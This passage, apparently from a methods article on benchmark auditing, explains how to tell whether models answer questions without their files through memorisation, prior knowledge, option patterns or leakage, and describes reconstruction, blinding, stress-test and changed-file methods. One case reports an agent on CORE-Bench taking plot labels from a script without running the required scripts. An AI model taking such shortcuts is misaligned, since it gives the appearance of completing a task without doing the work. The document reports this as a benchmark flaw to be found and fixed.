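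How a tester removes the evidence can also change the result substantially. In another experiment, agents searched a fixed collection of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the answer. Six models scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. The researchers attribute the drop to agents using search mainly to confirm answers they already have in mind, and abandoning correct ones when they find no support. The prompts may also have contributed, since the one without tools asked for a best guess and the one for searching asked for careful research. Whatever the cause, leaving agents with a search tool that can't find the evidence can make a benchmark look much harder to answer from memory than it is.

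LiveBrowseComp, the paper's new benchmark, has 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before its construction. The writers started from recent records of news, films, games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes, and filtered out widely known events. Reviewers then looked for older sources that could replace the recent ones and discarded any question that those sources could answer. They also discarded any question that one of three people could solve within 30 minutes.

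Without search, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points below their scores on BrowseComp. The new questions do not seem harder for people, who solved 31% of them and 30% of those from BrowseComp. The models therefore probably benefited from memory on BrowseComp even when they could search.

### Why some benchmarks need their material more

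The table compares relative drops across these benchmarks. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the models and scoring rules differ.

| Benchmark | Withheld material | Form of the answer | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackRepoQA | Public code repositories | Free text, scored by AI judges | 6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| LongSocialBench | Public discussions from 2008 to 2026 | Four options | 13% on average |
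| HotpotQA | Wikipedia passages | Short text, exact match | 38–59% |
| BrowseComp | Web search | Short text | 39% and 71% for two models |
| MexRegQA | Public regulations | Specific facts | 63–83% for ten models, about 34% for Fable 5 |
| LiveBrowseComp | Web search for recent facts | Short text | Over 90% |

Among the data-analysis benchmarks, QRData's drop of 40.5% is near the low end of HotpotQA's range, and DAEval's drop of 86.8% is larger than any in the table except LiveBrowseComp's.

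How much a model can answer from memory probably depends more on how widely people discuss a fact than on whether its source is public. The regulations behind MexRegQA are public, yet ten models each answered only 16 to 36 of the 98 questions without them. Of the 56 MexRegQA questions without passages, ten were about foreign or international rules, such as the Basel standards for banks. The model gpt-oss-120b answered eight of those ten correctly, but only 11 of the 46 about Mexican rules. At the other extreme, StackRepoQA's exact questions and accepted answers are on a popular public website.

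A precise answer format makes lucky guesses less likely, but it doesn't stop models from recalling answers. Random guessing among LongSocialBench's four options would score about 25%, and removing the options lowered accuracy by 7.6 points even when models had the full discussion. BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp both require short, specific answers, yet their scores without search are very different. SWE-bench Verified also has a demanding answer format, but models could sometimes reproduce lines of the fix from memory.

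Question writers can make general knowledge less useful by asking about details specific to the document, such as the number of obstacles in MGAL's question. They also need to test the questions on models. LongSocialBench avoided wording that gave away the answer, balanced the options and searched the web for leaked answers, yet models still scored 13 points above the floor from the question alone.

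The age of the material has a less consistent effect. On LongSocialBench, models did about as well on Hacker News discussions from 2026 (44.9%) as on Stack Exchange discussions from 2008 to 2018 (43.6%). Old discussions may offer little advantage because the questions are new, so a model that remembers a discussion still has to work out the answer. LiveBrowseComp's questions are both recent and obscure, so its low scores without search do not show whether recency or obscurity matters more. Its protection against answers from memory is also temporary, because later models can learn the same facts in training.

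## Finding out why questions can be answered without the file

In an appendix, Nie and colleagues describe two QRData questions that agents answered correctly without the files. One is "Is the smoke variable numerical or categorical?", which normally comes with a table called smoking.csv. The agent wrote no code and answered "categorical", reasoning that a column called "smoke" usually records whether someone smokes. Nie and colleagues attribute this to prior knowledge, which is probably right, although a random guess would also be correct half the time. The same reasoning would have failed if the column had held the number of cigarettes smoked per day.

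The other question normally comes with migraine.csv and asks which group in an acupuncture trial had the higher percentage of patients pain-free after 24 hours. The agent recognised the trial as a standard example from introductory statistics textbooks. It searched its folders for a data file, found only code, and typed in from memory that 10 of 43 patients in the treatment group and 2 of 46 in the control group were pain-free. It calculated 23.26% and 4.35%, and answered "treatment group".

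Nie and colleagues call the second case contamination. It fits the definition used here if the model trained on the textbook, because that definition includes a benchmark's source material. But nothing in the trace suggests that the model had trained on QRData itself. A model trained on the textbook but not on QRData could have responded in the same way.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If QRData's answers had leaked, new questions about the same tables could solve the problem. If the model knows the trial, new questions may be just as easy to answer without the file, because the four numbers are also enough to work out the difference between the groups or test its significance. If the file records only each patient's group and outcome, the four numbers summarise it completely.

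The agent may have answered correctly without remembering the trial. The question has only two sensible answers, and a model with no information about the trial would probably choose the treatment group, since treatments in textbook examples often work. The correct answer is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, and the four counts are much stronger evidence if they match the file.

### Reading the traces

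Traces are the easiest place to look for a cause, because the audit has already recorded them. They contain the model's account of how it reached its answer, sometimes with details that a tester can check, such as the counts in the acupuncture case. But this account can describe a method the model didn't use or omit one it did.

*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of evidence. The benchmark has 2,548 multiple-choice questions in Vietnamese, each with a picture such as a chart, a diagram or a traffic scene. Most come from school-leaving exams and driving tests. Five commercial models averaged 51.5% without the pictures, about 21 points lower than with them. Random choice would score 25.9%, so the models kept roughly 55% of their accuracy above chance.

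Dang and colleagues then sorted the no-picture answers of two models into four types, using a language model's labels that people checked.

| Type of answer | Claude Sonnet 4.0: share of answers | Of these, correct | Gemini 3 Pro: share of answers | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge or elimination of options | 63.1% | 52.3% | 77.8% | 67.7% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 36.3% | 4.7% | 25.2% |
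| Claimed memory of the question | 0% | | 9.9% | 54.2% |
| Picture not needed | 7.3% | 77.8% | 7.3% | 94.1% |

A model's output saying that it recalls a question is poor evidence of memorisation until someone has checked it. Gemini's output described 253 questions as recalled from exam collections, but Dang and colleagues checked all of them and could match only 56 to the original exam. Gemini was also right less often when its output cited recall than when it reasoned from knowledge or eliminated options.

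Dang and colleagues conclude that the models were using ordinary exam technique and that contamination does not explain the scores. The sorting supports this only in part. Answers that Gemini claimed to remember contributed about 5 points to its no-picture score of 64%, but a model can also remember an answer and present it as reasoning. Sonnet's answers labelled as random guesses were right 36.3% of the time, about ten points above chance. Over about 740 answers, that gap is too large to be luck, so some of them must have relied on real knowledge or a useful pattern.

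Dang and colleagues also removed the 56 matched questions, and average accuracy changed by 0.06 points. But they measured this on the normal run with pictures, so it gives little evidence of how much recall raised accuracy when there were no pictures. The largest category in the table also combines two causes, prior knowledge and pattern matching, which need different fixes.

### Asking the model to reproduce the data

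A reconstruction test gives the model part of a dataset and asks for the rest. It isolates memorisation, because nobody can derive a long list of exact measurements from general knowledge. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt et al., 2024) develops such tests for tables.

*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The researchers gave models such as GPT-4 the name of a graph and between none and three quarters of its contents. In one test, the model had to supply the missing variables. In another, it received all the variables and had to supply the missing arrows.

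Given all the variables but no arrows, the model reproduced three small, well-known graphs perfectly (an F1 score of 1.00) and scored between 0.36 and 0.49 on three larger ones. These scores reflect both memory and common sense, since a model can guess that an earthquake might set off an alarm without having seen the graph. Listing a graph's variables from its name alone is better evidence of memory. The model did this perfectly for a graph called Alarm, whose name gives little hint of its medical variables.

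Srivastava and colleagues repeated the tests on four graphs from studies that appeared after the models' training data ended. The model scored zero on the missing arrows every time, even when it was given three quarters of a graph's arrows. This fits the idea that it had memorised the old graphs. It may still have learned something about the subjects, since another method that prompts a language model for causes and effects reached an F1 score of 0.54 on one of the new graphs, about Alzheimer's disease.

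#### Checking recall digit by digit

A tester can distinguish exact recall of a number from a good estimate by checking successive digits. In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) did this for nine models from OpenAI and Google. They asked for measured or calculated properties of molecules without giving any examples. Among the answers with the right first digit, they counted how many also had the right second digit, then repeated this for the third. A model that can estimate only the rough size of a value should get the next digit right about one time in ten, while a model that has memorized the value should nearly always get it right.

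The test needs examples of both outcomes for comparison. Busch and colleagues used atomic weights and boiling points from Wikipedia, which models have almost certainly memorised, and a set of antiviral measurements from 2025, which they cannot have seen.

| Data | First three digits right | Second digit right, given the first | Third digit right, given the first two | Correlation with the true values |
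|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 0.33% | 10.8% | 12.2% | 0.78 |
| Lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat) | 0.33% | 11.6% | 11.0% | 0.39 |
| Atomization energy | 0.16% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 0.01 |
| Antiviral potency, unseen | 0.13% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.37 |
| Atomic weights, memorised | 95–100% | 99.9% | 97.7% | 1.00 |
| Boiling points, memorised | 16–78% | 81.7% | 83.8% | 0.88 |

The first three datasets have been public since before 2018, yet the models' answers look like those for the unseen data. The models still estimated solubility well, with a correlation of 0.78. Memorising exact values cannot explain this, so the models had most likely learned how solubility depends on a molecule's structure. Busch and colleagues point out that the test does not rule out approximate recall, in which a model has stored only a rough value, such as "about 3".

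For a benchmark about tables, a tester could give the model the file name, the column names and the first rows, and ask for the rows that follow. Only columns with many different values are worth scoring, because a model can often guess values like "male" or "0" correctly. The tester should repeat the test on a table created after the model's training cutoff.

However, a model can recall a table's rows without recalling the answers to questions about it, and vice versa. Many tutorials print the opening rows of famous tables, but those rows do not reveal the median of a column with hundreds of entries. The acupuncture agent recalled the totals for each group but may have been unable to reproduce a single patient's record. It is therefore worth asking for the statistics behind the question too, such as the size of each group.

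### Comparing items from before and after the training cutoff

A model cannot have memorised a dataset that appeared after its training data ended. If its accuracy without the file is much lower on new items than on old ones, memorisation may explain the difference. Prior knowledge and pattern matching should help about equally with both if the items are otherwise similar.

Old and new questions often aren't equally hard. The method that scored 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph scored 0.93 on Asia, an old graph of similar size. Memory of Asia probably contributed to the difference, but the Alzheimer's graph would be hard to guess whatever its age. Srivastava and colleagues report that the five experts behind it disagreed a good deal, and that the final version includes any arrow that two of them accepted. The later questions in StackRepoQA may also have been harder than the earlier ones.

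A tester can check whether old items were memorised or are just easier by running old and new items both with and without the file. Suppose accuracy on the old items is 80% with the file and 50% without it. If the new items score 70% and 40%, removing the file lowers accuracy by 30 points in both groups, and the new items are probably just harder. If the new items score 78% and 20%, the old items score much higher only without the file, as one would expect if the model had memorised them.

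#### New items in the old style

Another way to find the cause is to write new items that imitate the old ones. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) did this to explain an odd result with MNLI, a popular natural language inference benchmark. With every noun deleted from both sentences, models that answered without first reasoning kept 36–72% of their above-floor accuracy. On ANLI, for which people wrote hypotheses that fooled strong models, they kept only 14–29%. The models might have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely copied, or the remaining words might have revealed the answers.

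Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first looked for signs of contamination. Two of their models, both called OLMo 3, come from a family with public training data, so the researchers could search an earlier version of that data for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found the premises of over 70% of the items in ANLI's first two rounds but only 21% of those in MNLI. Yet the models coped better on MNLI. Within each benchmark, items whose premises were found in the data were no more robust than the others.

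Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also hid a word from each item and asked a model to restore it. The model restored 43–70% of the words in sentence-pair tasks, but this was not strong evidence of memorisation, because many of the hidden words also appeared in the other sentence of the pair, where the model could copy them. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, and it was about as high for ANLI as for MNLI. Anyone running a reconstruction test on a table should likewise check that the prompt does not contain the missing value.

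The new items provide the best evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, later than the training data of any model in the study. Two models that were not under test wrote the hypotheses. Some of the hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions, and others avoided its known giveaways, such as "not" in a contradiction. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the final set includes only those whose labels matched the intended answer.

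| Words removed from the new items | Above-floor accuracy retained, MNLI style | Above-floor accuracy retained, no giveaways |
|---|---|---|
| All nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

With the nouns removed, all eight models did better on the items in MNLI's style than on the others. Keeping only nouns and verbs reversed this order for every model tested, because it removed "not", "never" and similar words. Memorisation can't explain either result, since none of the models could have seen the items.

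This is good evidence that MNLI's writing style is enough to produce the odd result, but weaker evidence that models have not memorised MNLI. For the commercial models, the researchers found little sign on MNLI itself that items with giveaways were more robust, and they could not search those models' training data. The new items also have flaws, since a single volunteer checked most of them and the hypotheses without giveaways are longer.

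### Hiding names and descriptions

Blinding hides the names but keeps the data, unlike the series of no-file runs described earlier, which removes the names after removing the data. If blinding lowers accuracy with the file, the model was relying partly on recognising the dataset or its subject.

Busch and colleagues tested six degrees of blinding on the molecular data. This time they gave each model up to 1,000 example molecules with their values and asked it to predict the value for another one. Each molecule was written as a SMILES string, which describes its atoms and bonds in letters and symbols. The prompt either identified the property, called it a "molecular property", or called it a "sample property" and replaced every symbol in the strings with a different one. They tested each wording with the original values and with the values reversed and rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

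Complete blinding lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation with the true values from about 0.96 to 0.92 for solubility, and from 0.72 to 0.35 for lipophilicity. Because the digit test had found no exact recall of either dataset, the large fall for lipophilicity suggests that the model relied on prior knowledge. It does not show which knowledge mattered, since the altered strings hide general chemistry as well as the name of the property.

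Blinding can fail because it hides too little. Busch and colleagues also applied it to boiling points and atomic weights that the models had memorised. When they hid only the property's name, stronger models worked out the property from the examples. When they gave the name but altered the values, those models could undo the alteration. Recall fell to chance only after they also disguised the input strings, and even then 45 boiling points were too few to rule out a small leak. Similarly, renaming the columns of a famous passenger table to "column A" and "column B" would not stop a model from recognising the ages and fares in the rows.

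Blinding can also make a task easier. On atomization energies, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation rose from about 0.06 with full information to 0.44 with complete blinding. Busch and colleagues suggest that what the model had learned about the property was misleading. They also think the original values, which are large negative numbers often around −1,000, may be hard for language models to handle. A tester who hides names and rescales values at the same time can't tell which change altered the score.

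Some researchers use blinding as a precaution instead of a test. In *LLM-ACES*, Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026) use a language model to help find the equations behind a set of measurements. They leave out any description of the physical system and call its variables x₀, x₁ and so on, so that the model relies on reasoning and the data instead of memorised equations. Measuring how much memory would have helped would require running the same problems with the descriptions restored. Generic labels don't change an equation's form, so a model might still recognise a famous one.

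### Removing the question but keeping the options

On multiple-choice benchmarks, a tester can remove the question as well as the file. Any accuracy above the guessing floor must then come from the options. The correct option may stand out because it is longer, more precise or more cautious than the others. LongSocialBench may have had this kind of problem, since models beat the guessing floor when given only the options.

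Options can reveal the subject, though, so a high score does not always mean pattern matching. Given the options "the drug lowers blood pressure", "the drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug has no effect", a model may choose the first from general knowledge of drugs. The acupuncture question probably has the same weakness, since "treatment group" is the natural choice even without reading the question. "Numerical" and "categorical" don't hint at the subject, so a model does need the wording of the smoking question to answer it.

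A preference for answer options in certain positions seems to matter little on VMMU. When models were given the pictures, shuffling the options lowered accuracy by only 0.33 points on average.

A low score with options alone doesn't rule out patterns in the answers. CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and bookcases are the closer object in none of the 42 that include them. A model new to the benchmark would have no basis for using these patterns, but one that had seen some of the answers could learn them quickly.

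### Training a text-only model on part of the test set

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, developed a way to find such patterns, the Test-set Stress-Test. It measures how much a text-only model can learn from some of a benchmark's questions and answers that helps with the rest. Earlier work, such as the chest X-ray experiment described above, trained a text-only model on a large separate training set. Many benchmarks have no such set, so the stress test uses the benchmark itself:

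1. Remove the images or videos and keep the questions, options and correct answers.
2. Divide the questions at random into five equal groups.
3. Train a small language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and answers of four groups.
4. Test it on the fifth group. A multiple-choice question earns the probability the model gives to the correct option, and a numerical one earns partial credit for closeness.
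5. Start again from the original model and repeat until each group has been the test group once. Every question then has a score from a model that never trained on it.
6. Average the scores, and subtract the average that Qwen2-7B gets with no training on the benchmark.

The subtraction is important because it separates what the model could already answer from text alone, because of its earlier training, from what it gains from regularities in the benchmark. The whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout and contents of rooms in videos.

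| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | After training on the other groups | Gain in points | GPT-4o without images, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | Not reported |

The gains come from unrounded scores. GPT-4o's results are not directly comparable with Qwen's, which use probabilities instead of counting right answers.

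Training improved Qwen2-7B's results greatly on VSI-Bench but hardly at all on MMMU, a set of questions from academic subjects. The model did poorly on VSI-Bench before training. Most of that benchmark's questions were generated from templates, and the answers are unevenly distributed, with 2 being the answer to more than half of the counting questions. On MMMU, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that these answers come mostly from knowledge acquired in earlier training. In a related test without images, larger versions of another model did better on MMMU, as expected if they were relying on knowledge, but not on VSI-Bench.

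This conclusion about MMMU depends somewhat on the scoring. When Brown and colleagues counted correct answers instead of averaging probabilities, the gain was 5.4 points rather than −0.7, which is still much smaller than the 17.9 points on VSI-Bench. The result also does not separate prior knowledge from memorisation, since a model could have acquired either before the test. Separating them would require a reconstruction test or new items.

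The stress test can also reveal differences between benchmarks that score about the same in an ordinary no-image run. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, whose questions were selected to require their images. Training raised its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a pattern like MMMU's in BioASQ, a text benchmark of yes/no questions about biomedicine, each with passages of evidence. On the three most recent test sets, a simple classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer. But language models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the passages, measured by how well they ranked "yes" questions above "no" questions. They also showed no sign of memorisation, so they most likely relied on biomedical knowledge.

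#### What the gain can miss or exaggerate

Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions built from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score without the video rose from 25.9% to 44.7%, and its score with the video rose only slightly more. As with the chest X-ray model, this gain does not show that the models in an audit use the same patterns, but they may have trained on similar material. A developer who uses such training data could raise a model's score considerably without improving its vision.

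Some of the gain may come from learning that hardly counts as a shortcut. The model can learn the expected answer format, which matters most when it often fails to choose an option before training. Brown and colleagues gave such failures the credit a random choice would earn. If they had scored them as wrong, the gain on CV-Bench would have been 18.4 points instead of 13.1. The model can also learn facts about the world that a larger model already knows. For example, dishwashers vary little in size, so a few answers are enough to estimate the size of the next one.

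Questions that share a file cause another problem if they are split between the training groups and the test group. The model may then learn something about a particular room, for example, instead of a general pattern. Keeping all the questions about a room together reduced the gain on VSI-Bench only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The effect could be larger in a benchmark such as DAEval, where one table serves several questions, so the tester should keep each table's questions in one group.

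A small gain is harder to interpret, because a stronger model or more training might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. QRData has 411 questions, so each round would have only about 330 for training. A simpler program may be more useful for a benchmark that small. Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on features such as the kind of object and its average answer in the training groups. It runs in seconds and shows which features it used. No feature of a question must depend on that question's own answer. The tester can check this by scrambling the answers in the test group and confirming that the features stay the same.

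### From results to causes

A single question may need several of these tests, since a model may know the subject, remember the dataset and notice a pattern in the options at the same time. The table gives the most likely cause for each pattern of results. Memorisation, prior knowledge and luck are easiest to judge over a group of similar questions. A tester can often find prompt leakage by reading one prompt, as with the DiscoveryBench tasks that contained their answers.

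| Pattern of results | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|
| The model gives exact values that match the file, but cannot do so for a similar dataset from after its cutoff | Memorisation |
| The model gives no exact values, answers questions about new datasets on the same subject about as well, and does worse when the names are hidden | Prior knowledge |
| A text-only model gains many points from training on other questions in the benchmark, even with each file's questions kept together | Learnable patterns in the benchmark, which other models may or may not use |
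| Accuracy stays above the floor with the options alone, and falls when the options are rewritten to match in length and precision | Pattern matching on the options |
| The answer survives the loss of file and column names, but not the loss of one phrase in the question or description | Prompt leakage |
| No-file accuracy is close to the floor, and the correct answers change from run to run | Luck |
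| A search finds the benchmark's text in the training data, but the model does no better on those items than on others | Contamination with little effect on the score |
| Newer items have lower no-file accuracy, and their with-file accuracy is lower by about as much | Harder new items |
| The model says it remembers the question, but the details it gives do not match the source | Unknown, because the claim of recall is unreliable |

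## What the drop does not show about use of the file

A model's answers without its file do not show what it does when it has the file. The agent that typed the acupuncture counts from memory might have loaded migraine.csv and counted the patients if it had found the file.

A model can score well without its files and still use them when they are provided, and a benchmark can have shortcuts even if models score poorly without the files. Studies of natural language inference, the task of comparing a premise with a hypothesis, show that both are possible.

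### Models can use a file they could do without

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained two copies of RoBERTa, an early language model, on SNLI, the inference dataset mentioned earlier. The copy trained on the hypotheses alone scored 70%, and the copy trained on both sentences scored 91%. So the second copy could have got most of its answers from the hypothesis.

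To test whether a model used the premise, researchers edited premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one original premise, a little girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that judged by the hypothesis alone would still answer "contradiction".

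They edited 300 SNLI items and 300 from a related task, in which a new sentence strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. They chose items that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model got right, because those were most likely to contain giveaways. The full-input models gave the new label on about 73% of the edited SNLI items and 75% of the others. The word-counting models did so on only 16% and 24%.

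Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that their models had learned to use the whole input despite the giveaways. They call high partial-input scores "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be neglecting part of its input but don't prove that it is. The evidence is good for most kinds of edit, but the model was right only 42% of the time when the correct label changed from neutral to entailment. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and datasets, and found that some models rely on partial input, depending on the task and data.

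In the DSGym audit, agents kept about 60% of their accuracy on QRData without the files. A correct answer on QRData is therefore poor evidence that an agent analysed the table, but the agents may still have analysed it whenever they had it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of AI judges that look for errors in agents' work, likewise notes that a successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, but another test is needed to show that models use it.

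### Low no-file accuracy can hide shortcuts

Some shortcuts appear only when the model has the whole input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis. The two words together gave away the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
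|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and column, so neither word alone gives any information about the label. A model needs both sentences to use the code, but it can then score 100% without understanding either.

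Feng and colleagues also found a weaker shortcut of this kind in the original SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. For example, given the noun "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the model correctly answered "contradiction", probably because people near cameras in the training data tend to smile. This association could be called weak evidence rather than a flaw in the dataset, but the model still scored higher without the rest of the premise, and a hypothesis-only test would miss that gain.

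A data file can contain a shortcut too. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) describes a case from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research by running its code. The task was to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 found the labels in the plotting script and answered without running any of the scripts. It would probably have failed without the code, so a withheld-file ablation would have made the question look sound.

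Column names can have a similar effect. Suppose a question asks which measured factor best predicts lung capacity, without listing the factors. An agent without the file can't know the choices, but an agent with it can print the column names, see "height", "shoe_size" and "postcode", and answer "height" without calculating anything. The drop would be large even though the agent never used the data. Running the agent on a file with column names but no rows would reveal this.

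Refusals can also produce a large drop, and how often they occur depends on how the tester removes the evidence. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave five vision models an explicit "unknown" option. With no image, every model's rate of choosing it was 0.00. With heavy noise over the image, two of the models chose it about 80% of the time. A tester who used only noisy images might mistake these refusals for evidence that the two models needed the image.

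#### Clearing a benchmark with one small model

A low no-file score from one model is weak evidence about stronger ones. In *SuperMemory-VQA*, Alam, Siam and colleagues (2026) introduced 4,853 four-option questions about everyday activities that ten people recorded with camera glasses. To check for shortcuts, they gave Qwen3-8B, a small text-only model, the questions and options without the video or audio. It answered 242 of 1,017 questions correctly (23.8%), compared with 25% for random choice. They conclude that the questions leak very little information and cannot be solved from linguistic priors alone.

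The result probably rules out a large shortcut for Qwen3-8B on the questions tested, since sampling error is only about 2.6 points either way. But those questions all came from one participant's recordings, and stronger models might do better, as GPT-5.5 did on BrowseComp.

The answer options make the score harder to interpret. They include a correct answer, a vague one, a wrong one and "unanswerable", which is sometimes correct. Gemini-3-Flash, the best model in the study, scored 61.0% overall but 42.9% on the answerable questions. If both figures come from the same run, at least 32% of the questions must be unanswerable. A model that always chose "unanswerable" would then score 32% or more without any shortcut, while one that never chose it and guessed among the other three options would score 23% or less. It would be clearer to test only the answerable questions, remove the "unanswerable"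 option and compare the score with the 33% expected from guessing.

Qwen3-8B also had no opportunity to learn patterns in the options, such as how to spot the vague one. In the Test-set Stress-Test, scores on two benchmarks were almost equal before training but rose by very different amounts after it, so a score near chance doesn't rule out learnable patterns.

### The changed-file test

A changed-file test checks more directly whether an answer depends on the data. The tester alters the file so that the correct answer changes, then checks whether the model's answer changes with it. Here is an invented example with six patients.

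| Patient | Group | Days to recover, original file | Days to recover, changed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treatment | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | Treatment | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | Treatment | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Control | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | Control | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | Control | 9 | 6 |

The question is which group recovered faster on average, and by how many days. In the original file, the averages are 5 days for treatment and 8 for control, so the answer is "treatment, by 3 days". In the changed file, they are 9 days for treatment and 5 for control, so the answer is "control, by 4 days". The prompt is the same with both files. An agent that calculates the averages will change its answer, while one that assumes treatments work will name the treatment group both times.

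Asking for the number of days makes lucky guesses less likely to succeed. A model that picked a group at random would name the correct one in both runs a quarter of the time, but it would rarely also get both numbers right.

For a whole benchmark, the tester can take the questions that the model answered correctly with the original file and sort its answers with the changed file. Suppose there are 80 such questions, and the model gives the new correct answer to 62, the old answer to 8 and some other answer to 10. Two rates summarise this:

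follow rate = new correct answers ÷ questions = 62 ÷ 80 = 78%

reversion rate = old answers ÷ questions = 8 ÷ 80 = 10%

Reversions are the best sign that an answer did not come from the data, at least when there are many possible answers. The other 10 answers are ambiguous, because the changed file may be harder to analyse or the model's answers may vary between runs. Running the model on the original file twice shows how much variation to expect.

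As far as possible, the two files should differ only in the values that matter. *MemoReason* (2026), which tests how memory affects reasoning over documents, points out that some earlier studies compared fictitious documents with a different, factual benchmark. Others regenerated the passages, which could move the evidence or change the sentences around it. A lower score might then mean that the material was harder, not that the model couldn't rely on memory. *MemoReason* avoids this by building factual and fictitious documents from the same templates.

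Well-known data pose another problem. If an altered Titanic file shows more men than women surviving, an agent may decide that the file is corrupt and report the historical result. The tester would count this as a reversion, even though the agent had to read the data to notice the conflict. Testers can check for this by reading the traces of reverted answers before drawing conclusions.

#### Results with altered tables and images

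Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, ran this kind of test on a football database. They kept its structure but changed facts that models were likely to know, such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' dates of birth. They then wrote 214 matched pairs of questions at three levels: looking up a value in one table, doing so across several tables, and reasoning over several tables and dates. The table gives the accuracy of four of their ten models on the original and changed data.

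| Model | One table | Several tables | Several tables and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4% → 100.0% | 94.9% → 88.6% | 94.6% → 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0% → 100.0% | 94.9% → 84.8% | 77.0% → 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4% → 96.7% | 89.9% → 69.6% | 66.2% → 55.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5% → 68.9% | 78.5% → 35.4% | 40.5% → 31.1% |

The stronger models followed the changed data almost perfectly when they only had to read one value, and less well when they had to combine tables. Wang and Liu conclude that models rely on familiar facts more often as the reasoning gets harder. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the gap in accuracy between the original and changed data grew from 0 to 10 to 19 points as the difficulty increased. But for seven of the ten models, the gap was smaller at the hardest level than at the middle one, partly because accuracy with the original data was already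 low and could not drop as far.

The gaps probably reflect both recalled facts and other errors. Wang and Liu read the models' explanations and found that many cited real-world knowledge, but they had not yet counted how often a wrong answer matched the original database. They also did not test the models without the tables, so it is unclear which facts the models knew. The models read the tables as text. An agent that runs code may be less affected, because code that averages a column works the same way on familiar and unfamiliar values.

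*Seeing without Looking* applied a similar test to images. It replaced the thing a question asked about with something else, so a model using the image should never answer "yes". Six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. Some of these answers may be vision errors, where the model used the image but misidentified what it contained.

### Shuffled and swapped files

A tester can shuffle each column separately to remove the answer from the file instead of replacing it with a new one. Each column keeps its values, but any relationship between columns disappears except what remains by chance, which can be a lot in a small table. Shuffling the six original recovery times would give the treatment group the values 4, 5 and 6 again one time in 20, so the tester has to recalculate the answer after each shuffle.

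Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, used shuffling to test an agent based on GPT-5.2-Codex. They gave it 11 real datasets, each with a yes/no research question, such as whether referees give more red cards to football players with darker skin. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). For each dataset, it did 100 runs with the real data and 100 with shuffled data, under small variations in the prompt, the column names and the columns supplied. Rewolinski and colleagues then measured how far the two sets of answers overlapped:

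overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_shuffled are smoothed distributions of the agent's answers. Their overlap ranges from 0, when they are completely separate, to 1, when they are identical.

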